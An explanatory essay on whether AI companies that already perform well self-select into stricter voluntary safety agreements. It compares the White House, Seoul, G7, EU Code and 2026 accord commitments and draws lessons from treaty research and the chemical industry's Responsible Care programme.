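# Self-selection in voluntary AI safety agreements: do better-performing firms join the stricter ones?

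## Voluntary AI agreements and the self-selection problem

A voluntary AI safety agreement is a set of safety or governance promises that an AI company may decline without breaking the law. Since 2023, governments have sponsored several, covering areas such as testing before release, protecting models from theft, and outside audits. A company that publicly accepts an agreement, in whole or in a stated part, is a signatory. Because companies choose whether to join, those that do may already differ from those that don't. Economists call this self-selection, and it makes judging from outside whether an agreement has changed anything difficult.

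Even if signatories were always safer than other companies, that wouldn't show that the agreements work, because safer companies may be more likely to sign. There is some evidence that signatories are safer. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on a scale that tops out at 4.3. The three best scores went to Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), all covered by promises their companies made to the White House in 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that made no such promises, got 0.47. The pattern has exceptions, such as Mistral, which signed the EU's code but came last with 0.33.

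Even if signatories scored higher, that wouldn't show that signing made them safer. A company that already employs people to test its models for dangerous abilities gives up little by promising to test them, and it would probably have scored well without an agreement. DeepSeek, a low scorer, had little chance to sign the White House commitments because it was founded in China the same summer the White House was gathering them. Home country is a confounder here, meaning a feature that affects both signing and safety performance. The scoring may also favor signatories, because the Index counts participation in several agreements among its 37 indicators.

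### The main agreements

Five agreements come up repeatedly in the evidence on AI companies.

| Agreement | Date | Who could join | What signatories promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023; more companies in September 2023 and July 2024 | Companies that the White House approached; 16 in all | Eight promises, including security testing before release and public reports on capabilities and limits | No outside body |
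| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Code of conduct October 2023; reporting since February 2025 | Any organisation that develops advanced AI | Answers to a common questionnaire about how it manages risk | The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Leading developers from any country; 16 at launch | A public safety framework with risk thresholds, and no development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below them | No outside body |
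| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | Any current or future provider of general-purpose models | Measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security | The European Commission's AI Office |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Companies at a White House lunch; six signed | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review the results | Auditors whom each company hires |

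The promises in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) vary in how easily a company could break them. Some are fairly definite, such as internal and external security testing before release, safeguards for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Others, such as the promise to develop AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges", are so loose that a breach is hard to imagine. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made these promises on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability), when the White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action. The White House announced Apple as the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

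The British and South Korean governments secured the Seoul commitments at a summit in May 2024. The first sixteen signatories included companies from outside North America and Europe, among them Samsung, Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai). The companies agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The G7 framework has no signing ceremony, and the closest equivalent is filing a report with the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that runs the scheme.

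The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the newest and shortest of the five agreements. It fits on one page and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump signed it alongside executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. The text leaves room for tougher rules and includes a line that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft and Amazon had representatives at the lunch but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). They differ from DeepSeek, a non-signatory in 2023, because they were offered the chance to sign.

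There are related voluntary schemes besides these five. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A company can decide separately for each model, so the term "signatory" doesn't quite fit. Several of the same companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

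### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU Code is voluntary in a narrower sense than the other four, because the duties it covers are binding under the EU's AI Act. The Act imposes duties on all providers of general-purpose AI models, and further duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk", which it presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can use the Code to show that they are meeting these duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all these providers, while its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The European Commission says the Code adds no obligations beyond the Act's.

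A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet its legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must show compliance by other adequate means and explain to the AI Office how its measures meet the law, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

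Companies can also sign only part of the code. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright another way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta had already said that it would not sign by the time the first list of 26 companies came out on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

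The legal duties began to apply the next day. The AI Office undertook that, for the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet put every measure in place. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*. Signing may reduce a fine, because the Commission must take account of commitments made in codes of practice when it sets the amount, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

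Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies that signed the Code could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" seems too strong, given that Meta legally refused to sign. But the complaint reflects a real difference from the other agreements, because a company that refuses this one could lose regulatory benefits that the others don't offer.

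Companies that stay out of the Code have the same legal duties as those that sign it, whereas companies that stayed out of the 2023 White House commitments had no obligations under them. Comparing signatories with non-signatories to measure the Code's effect can therefore show, at best, what signing adds to the law. The comparison misses any effect the AI Act has on both groups, so the Code's estimated effect could be near zero even if the Act transformed the industry.

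### What makes an agreement stringent

Whether better-performing companies join stricter agreements depends on what "stricter" means. Stringency has three parts: how much an agreement demands beyond ordinary practice, how far anyone checks compliance, and how far anyone punishes breaches. An agreement can be strong on one and weak on another. The ranking below is a judgement based on the agreements' terms, with 1 as the most stringent and an equals sign for ties.

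| Agreement | Depth of demand | Checking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seoul commitments | 2 | 4= | 2= |
| White House accord | 3 | 2 | 2= |
| White House commitments | 4 | 4= | 2= |
| G7 reporting framework | 5 | 3 | 2= |

The depth column is the most debatable. The Code ranks first because its safety chapter sets out detailed procedures for managing severe risks, while the other agreements mostly state aims. But the Commission says the Code demands nothing beyond the law, so it would rank last if obeying the law counts as ordinary practice. Seoul could reasonably rank first instead, because it contains the most drastic promise of the five, to hold back a model altogether. However, each company sets its own thresholds for doing so, and a lenient threshold makes the promise less demanding. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies' frameworks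 sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and several companies have since weakened their pledges to pause.

The ranking of the two White House documents is also open to dispute. The 2023 commitments cover more topics, including watermarks for AI-generated content and research on bias. The 2026 accord ranks higher here because it calls for ongoing oversight of each company through internal controls, an outside auditor and directors who must read the auditor's findings. Someone who cares more about breadth would reverse the order.

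The Code clearly ranks first on checking because a public authority monitors whether signatories adhere to it. The accord ranks second, though only tentatively, because each company picks and pays its own auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported in December that the signatories had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, but that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work. A government task force follows the accord's progress, and in October it told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Readers who distrust auditors paid by the companies they audit might prefer the G7 framework, whose reports are public and follow a common format. The Seoul and 2023 commitments leave the checking to anyone who reads what the companies publish.

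Of the five agreements, only the Code is linked to a fine, and its first-place ranking needs a caveat. The fine is for breaching the AI Act, and it applies to companies whether or not they signed the Code. If anything, signing lowers the penalty a company can expect. On a strict reading, none of the five agreements has a penalty of its own.

The other four rely on reputation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. American consumer law might offer one, since the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that make deceptive public promises. But Duball pointed out that Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

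No single ranking of agreements by strictness fits every company, because the same text can require a bigger change from one than from another. By July 2026, Anthropic's safety framework already included commitments to third-party audits, while the Future of Life Institute was still urging Meta to set up auditing of its framework. When both companies signed the accord's audit clause two months later, Meta was, on paper, taking the bigger step.

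An agreement's stringency can also change after companies sign. The accord had no dates in September. By December its signatories had also agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, so they now face firmer terms than the ones they first accepted. Companies can also help shape the terms. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated the accord's first draft, as Stan reported, about a year after Meta turned down the EU Code. When a future signatory drafts an agreement, its stringency partly reflects what the signatories were already willing to do. Strict terms and good companies could then be correlated without either one improving the other.

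### Splitting the gap in two

All of this can go into one line of arithmetic. Take any measure of safety on which a higher score is better, and define three averages:

- *A* is the score that signatories actually get.
- *B* is the score that the other companies actually get.
- *C* is the score that signatories would have got, over the same period, had they not signed.

*C* is the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because each signatory did sign. Subtracting *C* from the observed gap and adding it back changes nothing, which gives:

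**A − B = (A − C) + (C − B)**

The observed gap equals the effect on signatories plus selection bias. The effect on signatories, *A* − *C*, is the average difference between what they did and what they would have done without signing. Selection bias, *C* − *B*, is the part of the gap that would exist even if nobody had signed.

Statisticians usually write the same identity with *S* = 1 for companies that sign and *S* = 0 for those that don't, *Y*₁ for a company's score if it signs, *Y*₀ for its score if it does not, and E for an average:

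E[*Y*₁ | *S* = 1] − E[*Y*₀ | *S* = 0] = E[*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ | *S* = 1] + (E[*Y*₀ | *S* = 1] − E[*Y*₀ | *S* = 0])

The vertical bar means "among", so the first term on the right is the average effect of signing among the companies that signed.

Suppose signatories score 70 on average and other companies score 45, a difference of 25 points. If the signatories were already careful companies and would have scored 65 without the agreement, its effect is 70 − 65 = 5 points. The remaining 65 − 45 = 20 points are selection bias. Attributing the whole difference to the agreement would overstate its effect by a factor of five.

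The published scores of 70 and 45 are consistent with the agreement having helped, done nothing or done harm. If the signatories would otherwise have scored 45, like everyone else, the agreement raised their scores by 25 points. If they would have scored 70 anyway, it had no effect. They might even have scored 75 if signing had not become a substitute for harder work, in which case the agreement lowered their scores by 5 points. Scoring more companies would make the estimates of *A* and *B* more precise but would provide no information about *C*.

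Simply comparing signatories with everyone else means using *B* as a stand-in for *C*. Researchers call the companies used this way the comparison group, and much of the work in this field tries to find a better one or to use the signatories' own earlier scores as a guide.

The identity always holds as algebra, but its terms can be misread. Calling *C* − *B* the gap that would exist "if nobody had signed" assumes that the agreement doesn't affect non-signatories. If they copy the signatories' published frameworks, their 45 points already include some of the agreement's effect, and the comparison will underestimate it. If the scale also awards points for signing, part of the 5-point gain may come from the signature alone.

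The effect on signatories also doesn't show what the agreement would do for the companies that stayed out. A careful company that moves from 65 to 70 had little left to fix. A laggard at 45 might gain far more from the same terms, or might sign and ignore them. A government considering a compulsory agreement needs to know how it would affect the laggards, but the 5-point gain was measured only in companies that volunteered.

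Selection bias can also make an agreement look less effective than it is. Suppose weak companies are the most eager to join because they have the most to gain from looking responsible. They would score 40 without the agreement and score 50 with it, while the companies that saw no need to join score 55. The signatories then score 5 points lower than the other companies, even though signing raised their scores by 10.

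## Why firms that already perform well sign demanding agreements

There are reasons to expect careful companies to sign voluntary agreements, and stricter agreements to attract more careful companies, though weak companies may also be eager to sign to look responsible. The simplest reason is that careful companies give up little by promising what they already do. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the White House commitments of July 2023, described all the promises except watermarking as fairly easy to fulfil and noted that some companies might already be keeping them.

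### A simple model of joining

Give each company a quality score *q*, and let the agreement set a standard *s* on the same scale. A company below the standard has to improve by *s* − *q* points, and each point costs it *c*. Signing brings a benefit *b*, such as goodwill from regulators. The company signs if the benefit at least covers the cost:

**b ≥ c(s − q)**, or equivalently **q ≥ s − b/c**

A company will improve by at most *b*/*c* points to get the benefit of signing. A company already at or above the standard doesn't need to improve, so it always signs.

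Suppose ten companies have scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and *b*/*c* is 20. If the standard is 40, the nine companies that score at least 20 sign. If the standard is 80, the cutoff rises to 60 and five companies sign. Assume that signatories below the standard rise exactly to it and all other scores stay the same.

| | Standard of 40 | Standard of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that sign | 9 | 5 |
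| Signatories' average without the agreement | 60 | 80 |
| Signatories' average with it | 63.3 | 86 |
| Other companies' average | 10 | 30 |
| Observed gap | 53.3 | 56 |
| Selection bias | 50 | 50 |
| Effect on signatories | 3.3 | 6 |

Selection bias accounts for almost all of the gap under both agreements. Only two companies change their behaviour under either one, one by 20 points and the other by 10. The stricter agreement has a larger average effect only because those 30 points are spread over five signatories instead of nine.

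Doubling the standard raises the signatories' starting average from 60 to 80, so better companies do join the stricter agreement. But selection bias stays at 50 points, because the companies that drop out also raise the average of the non-signatories. This exact match depends on the companies' scores being evenly spaced. If the four companies at 20, 30, 40 and 50 had all scored 55 instead, the gap between signatories and non-signatories would be 58.9 points under the lenient standard and 40 under the strict one. The effect on signatories would be zero under the lenient standard and 6 points under the strict one, so comparing the gaps would wrongly favor the lenient agreement.

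In this example, the size of the benefit matters more than the standard. With no benefit and a standard of 80, only the three companies that already meet the standard sign. The gap between signers and non-signers is 50 points, but the agreement has no effect. If the benefit makes up to 40 points of improvement worthwhile, seven companies sign and improve by a combined 100 points, up from 30 in the original case.

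The model unrealistically assumes that signatories keep their promises and that every company faces the same costs and benefits. If a company can sign and then do nothing, its costs no longer depend on how well it performs, so poor performers may sign too.

### What companies gain by signing

One possible benefit is a better reputation. Customers and governments can't easily see how carefully a company tests its models, so careful companies want a way to prove their care. Signing can serve as proof if it costs careless companies more than careful ones. Economists call this signalling. In the example with a standard of 80, an observer who knew the costs and benefits could infer that every signatory had started at 60 or above.

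Signing a demanding agreement is evidence that a company is careful only if somebody checks compliance, since otherwise a careless company could sign just as easily. A signature on the EU's general-purpose AI Code should therefore be more informative than one on the Seoul or 2023 White House commitments. The European Commission says that the Code's signatories benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about the measures they take. It makes a weaker claim for its separate code on labelling AI-generated content, whose signatories "signal their intention to promote public trust in AI". The Commission names Meta, which refused to sign the general-purpose Code, among the backers of the labelling code, so the same company can evidently find one code worth signing and another not.

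Some benefits of an agreement go only to its signatories. According to the European Commission, signatories of the general-purpose Code have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. A seat on it is useful to a company that expects to argue about what the Code requires. Signatories also share a reputation, so careful companies have a reason to want strict entry terms, because membership is worth little to them if any company can get it.

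A strict standard can also burden weaker rivals. A company scoring 90 already meets a standard of 80, while one scoring 30 would have to improve by 50 points. The rival can refuse to sign a voluntary agreement, so this only works if refusing would also hurt it. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that it would. They pointed to the extra work of proving compliance another way, and predicted that American courts might treat a refusal as a lack of reasonable care, though they cited no case.

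The Code's wording could add to the burden. Its safety chapter requires signatories to meet the "state of the art", according to *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026). If regulators judge the state of the art by what the best companies do, each improvement by a leading company raises the standard that other signatories must meet.

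But the lobbying over the Code suggests that burdening rivals wasn't the leading companies' main aim. Nemitz and Oueslati themselves complained that a few leading American companies were pressing for a weaker text. Companies that wanted to raise their rivals' costs would more likely have pushed for a stronger one, at least in the areas where they were ahead.

Companies may also sign together in the hope of delaying regulation. The DeepLearning.AI article suggested that voluntary guidelines could ease the pressure for top-down control if companies followed them in good faith. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, were unsure whether the White House commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on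 Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*), which is consistent with either possibility.

A government might have good reasons to accept promises instead of rules. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a race between developers and found that punishing all risk-taking could leave society worse off. In every short-term race they considered, outcomes were good when developers could choose whether to make binding safety agreements and faced sanctions if they broke them. The White House commitments had no sanctions for breaking them, so the result offers them little support.

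The hope of delaying regulation doesn't fully explain who signs, because if the promises do hold off a law, companies that didn't sign escape it too. Each company would therefore prefer the others to make the promises. The largest companies still have the most reason to sign, because they would bear much of the regulation and their absence would be obvious. Signatories would then differ from other companies more in size than in safety, and size is a likely confounder because a large company can also afford a large safety team. The hope of delaying regulation is also a poor explanation for the EU Code, since the AI Act was already law when companies signed.

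### Who is invited and who writes the text

Governments sometimes do much of the sorting before companies decide whether to sign. *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the White House left Meta out of a May 2023 meeting on AI for companies "currently leading in the space". Meta was still among the seven companies that made promises that July. "Leading" presumably referred to how strong a company's models were, but companies with the strongest models also tend to have the money and staff for safety work. Inviting companies based on capability can therefore produce a group of signatories with above-average safety.

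The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company well behind the leaders had little to promise. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to suit them. Wang and colleagues point out that the September commitments covered models more powerful than each company's own best.

Companies also influence what the agreements say. Officials wrote the July 2023 terms in consultation with technology leaders, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU Code and about 1,000 participants could comment, but the European Commission invited model providers to dedicated workshops because the Code was mainly addressed to them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, recommended the Code to providers as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs",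 according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "structural advantages" in drafting the Code and had weakened its rules on advanced AI. Nemitz and Oueslati added that companies could gain leverage by threatening not to sign, because some in the EU measured the Code's success by whether big American companies signed it. In the model's terms, a company that helps write the agreement, as Meta did with the White House accord, can move *s* towards its own *q*.

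The signatories' own statements fit this account. In a July 2025 update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), OpenAI said that it had taken part in drawing up the Code and that signing "reinforces" many measures it already had. Anthropic said that the safety frameworks required by the Code "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. Both companies benefit from presenting themselves as the source of the rules, so these statements probably overstate their influence, but the policies they refer to did predate the Code.

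### When high compliance means little

Political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. Some observed that countries mostly kept their treaties even when nobody punished violations, and concluded that enforcement mattered little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that countries choose which treaties to make, and tend to choose ones they can easily keep.

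They illustrated the mistake with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, so she learns little from counting mistakes unless she also allows for the difficulty of the music.

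For treaties, the counterpart of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. For companies, depth is the effect that full compliance would have on signatories. Depth can vary widely even when every signatory complies. In the ten-company example, compliance is complete in every version, yet the average effect ranges from zero to about 14 points.

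Downs and colleagues also argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. In their numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Two periods of retaliation against a country that cheats can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the payoffs they assumed.

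The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues is mixed. They cite research concluding that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals codified reductions that polluters were already prepared to make, and they say that most of the cuts came before the treaty was ratified. But several arms agreements from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues discount these because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its weapons anyway. They may be right, but it is also uncertain what would have happened without the treaties that support their case.

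Compliance can be high even when an agreement demands costly changes. From 1954 to 1978, oil tankers discharged far more oil at sea than international rules allowed. A new agreement then required them to install separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Compliance was almost perfect. Ports could turn away or detain ships without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost an operator about $20,000. Compliance figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the cost of complying and the penalty for refusing.

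Downs and colleagues suggest that an agreement might go deeper by admitting only countries that will rarely need to break it, though they say they don't know whether there is a trade-off between depth and breadth. Applied to AI companies, this policy would deliberately strengthen self-selection, but it could still be worthwhile if the members then agreed to do things that none of them would do alone.

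### How close the EU Code is to existing practice

Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at the time of signing as a rough substitute for what would have happened without the agreement. For the EU Code, that means comparing the text with the safety policies companies already had. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025) says that the Code's safety framework mirrors policies that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, but is more specific. For instance, it requires companies to set risk thresholds in advance. Prović works at the EU AI Office, which oversees the Code.

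The companies' safety policies and the Code cover many of the same subjects. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation research organisation METR, sets extracts from twelve companies' policies beside related passages of the Code. All twelve policies cover safeguards for released models, accountability and future updates, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to tests that bring out a model's full capabilities. These counts measure only whether a policy covers a topic, so a vague sentence can count as much as a detailed procedure.

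Companies differ more in their governance measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the Code's requirements with the published practices of eight developers. The Code requires a committee or independent body to oversee risk management. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, already reviewed decisions about risk, and a committee of OpenAI's board could reverse management's decisions. Meta's framework did not make clear who was on the leadership team that made decisions about risk, and xAI's named no oversight body. Neither framework mentioned audits. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no public safety framework.

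The joining model predicts some of these decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI were already close to meeting the text's requirements and signed, while Meta was further from meeting them and refused. But xAI signed the safety chapter despite the gaps in its own practices, so distance from the standard can't fully explain who signs, and these are only four companies.

The Anthropic and OpenAI policies in the comparison date from May and April 2025, before the final Code came out in July. The Meta, xAI and newest Google DeepMind documents came out after it, so the Code could have caused any resemblance to it. Even the two earlier policies appeared while drafts of the Code were being discussed, although both companies had published their first policies in 2023.

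The Seoul commitments may also be part of the reason many of the twelve policies exist. Of the sixteen original signatories, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). For those three, the promise to publish a framework required little new work. Most of the other policies came after Seoul. If Seoul helped prompt them, the EU Code looks shallow in part because an earlier voluntary agreement had already changed what companies did.

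An agreement made up entirely of commitments that some company has already made could still require large changes from every signatory, including the best. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%. The scores cover what the documents promise, which may differ from what the companies do.

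Companies could provide better evidence on depth. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish reports on the actions they took for each commitment, partly to clarify whether they did anything they would not have done anyway. Companies have a reason to exaggerate how much they changed, but outsiders could check a list of specific, dated changes.

### Preventing backsliding

An agreement that only writes down existing practice may still be useful, because companies might otherwise abandon that practice. Suppose a company scores 80 and signs an agreement with a standard of 80. Without the agreement, competitive pressure would have lowered its score to 70 within two years. The agreement keeps it at 80, so the effect is 10 points, although the company has not visibly changed. Downs and colleagues define depth relative to what would have happened without the agreement, so this agreement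 is deep by their definition. It looks shallow only if the company's score at signing is used as the baseline.

A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and 2026, though a new version can also strengthen a policy.

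Stelling and colleagues argue that if a company states the maximum risk it will accept, outsiders can see when it raises the limit. The EU Code also requires signatories to keep a changelog explaining how and why they have changed their frameworks, as the Future of Life Institute notes. California's SB 53 law goes further and allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation.

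An agreement offers more protection when it is harder to escape. A company can loosen the thresholds it set for itself under the Seoul commitments, but it would still be bound by the AI Act if it left the EU Code. A leading company may find a promise easy to keep when it signs but much harder later, when a rival is about to release a stronger model. Whether it keeps the promise could then depend on penalties that seemed unnecessary at first.

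## Why poor performers also sign and some stronger firms refuse

When nobody checks compliance, signing is no harder for a careless company than for a careful one, and the companies with the worst records may gain the most from being listed. Economists call it adverse selection when poor performers are more likely to join because they benefit more.

Suppose outsiders judge each of the ten companies, which score from 10 to 100, on its own record unless it signs, and treat every signatory as if it scored 60. The paperwork is a burden equivalent to 5 points, and nobody has to improve. A company that scores 30 gains 30 points of reputation by signing, which outweighs the paperwork, while a company that scores 90 would lose 30 points. The five companies that score 50 or less therefore sign. They average 50 points less than the others, 30 against 80, although the agreement has not changed any company's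 score.

Companies should stop seeking this label once outsiders learn who holds it. If outsiders rate every signatory at 30, signing benefits only the companies at 10 and 20, and after two more rounds of the same reasoning nobody signs. Adverse selection can therefore last only while outsiders can't see how signatories perform, or while some strong companies stay in for other reasons.

### Who joined Responsible Care

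The best-known test comes from the American chemical industry. Its reputation had suffered after accidents such as the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. The share of the public with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a programme that was compulsory for members.

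The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

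King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared Responsible Care members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Responsible Care had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because these members were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

American facilities above a certain size must report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme, so King and Lenox didn't have to rely on what members chose to disclose. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol. To avoid giving companies worse scores just for being big or making a dirty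 product, they predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction. A company's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size.

Companies with higher emissions than predicted and companies in dirtier branches of the industry were more likely to be members in 1990. Members also tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals. The link with emissions was statistically clear but weak. From 1990 to 1996, the correlation between membership and relative emissions was only 0.08, compared with 0.30 for company size.

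The 1990 result is also weaker evidence about joining because the association dated back to 1872, and many of its members had presumably joined for the lobbying long before Responsible Care existed. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, because they knew that membership included the programme. They too were dirtier than the companies that stayed out, but the coefficient was about half the size. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving.

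King and Lenox suggested that dirtier companies might join as a kind of insurance, because after an accident they could argue that they had followed accepted practice. They also pointed out that these companies had the most to learn from other members. A company that joins to learn isn't hiding anything, but emissions data can't separate the two motives. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, and so looked dirtier than they were.

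Members didn't clean up faster after joining. On the relative scale, they improved by 0.045 points a year less than comparable non-members, a small difference given that companies' annual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, a test that depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They described the evidence of slower improvement as weak, but found no evidence of faster improvement.

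The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After Responsible Care began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points. Subtracting the coefficient for members from that figure gives members a rise of only about 2 points. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it, and so helped improve their performance more than that of its own members.

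Once a company has the label, it has less reason to make an effort, a problem economists call moral hazard. This is different from adverse selection, but the two often occur together because lax checking encourages both. A good study should count moral hazard as part of the agreement's real effect, whereas adverse selection distorts the comparison between members and non-members.

Emissions also reflect only part of what companies agreed to do under Responsible Care. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes research from 1995 on 16 mid-sized companies that had adopted the programme. Some had done little beyond documenting their existing practices. But all 16 had set up audits of how their carriers handled chemicals, and all said they now required much more of their distributors.

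### Expulsion, loners and latecomers

If lax enforcement attracts poor performers, the threat of expulsion should deter them. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a study by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 American companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier companies tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

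Enforcement differed greatly between two chemical industry codes. According to Nash, the association behind Responsible Care said it had expelled no members, although some reportedly resigned under pressure to improve. The National Association of Chemical Distributors ended the memberships of three companies in 1995 after they refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. It ended nine more memberships when companies refused on-site audits, which it had voted in 1998 to require.

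Lenox acknowledged that the link with expulsion was speculative, and four programmes are too few to confirm it. Trade-association codes also differ in other ways that could affect who joins. The textile industry's code was optional for the association's members, and about a third took part. Nash reported that the participants tended to supply brands such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct. A company like that may join to please its customers, whatever the penalty for falling short. A chemical company, by contrast, had to accept Responsible Care to benefit from its association's lobbying.

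Some strong performers may avoid a programme. Lenox called them "loners", meaning companies that control their pollution without joining the industry's effort. They may already run a system that membership would disrupt, or they may worry that weak members will damage their reputation. The evidence for the worry about reputation is thin. Lenox cited a conversation with one fund manager, who said that some Wall Street analysts saw Responsible Care members as overly conservative. If loners are common, they raise the average performance of non-members and make the programme look worse by comparison.

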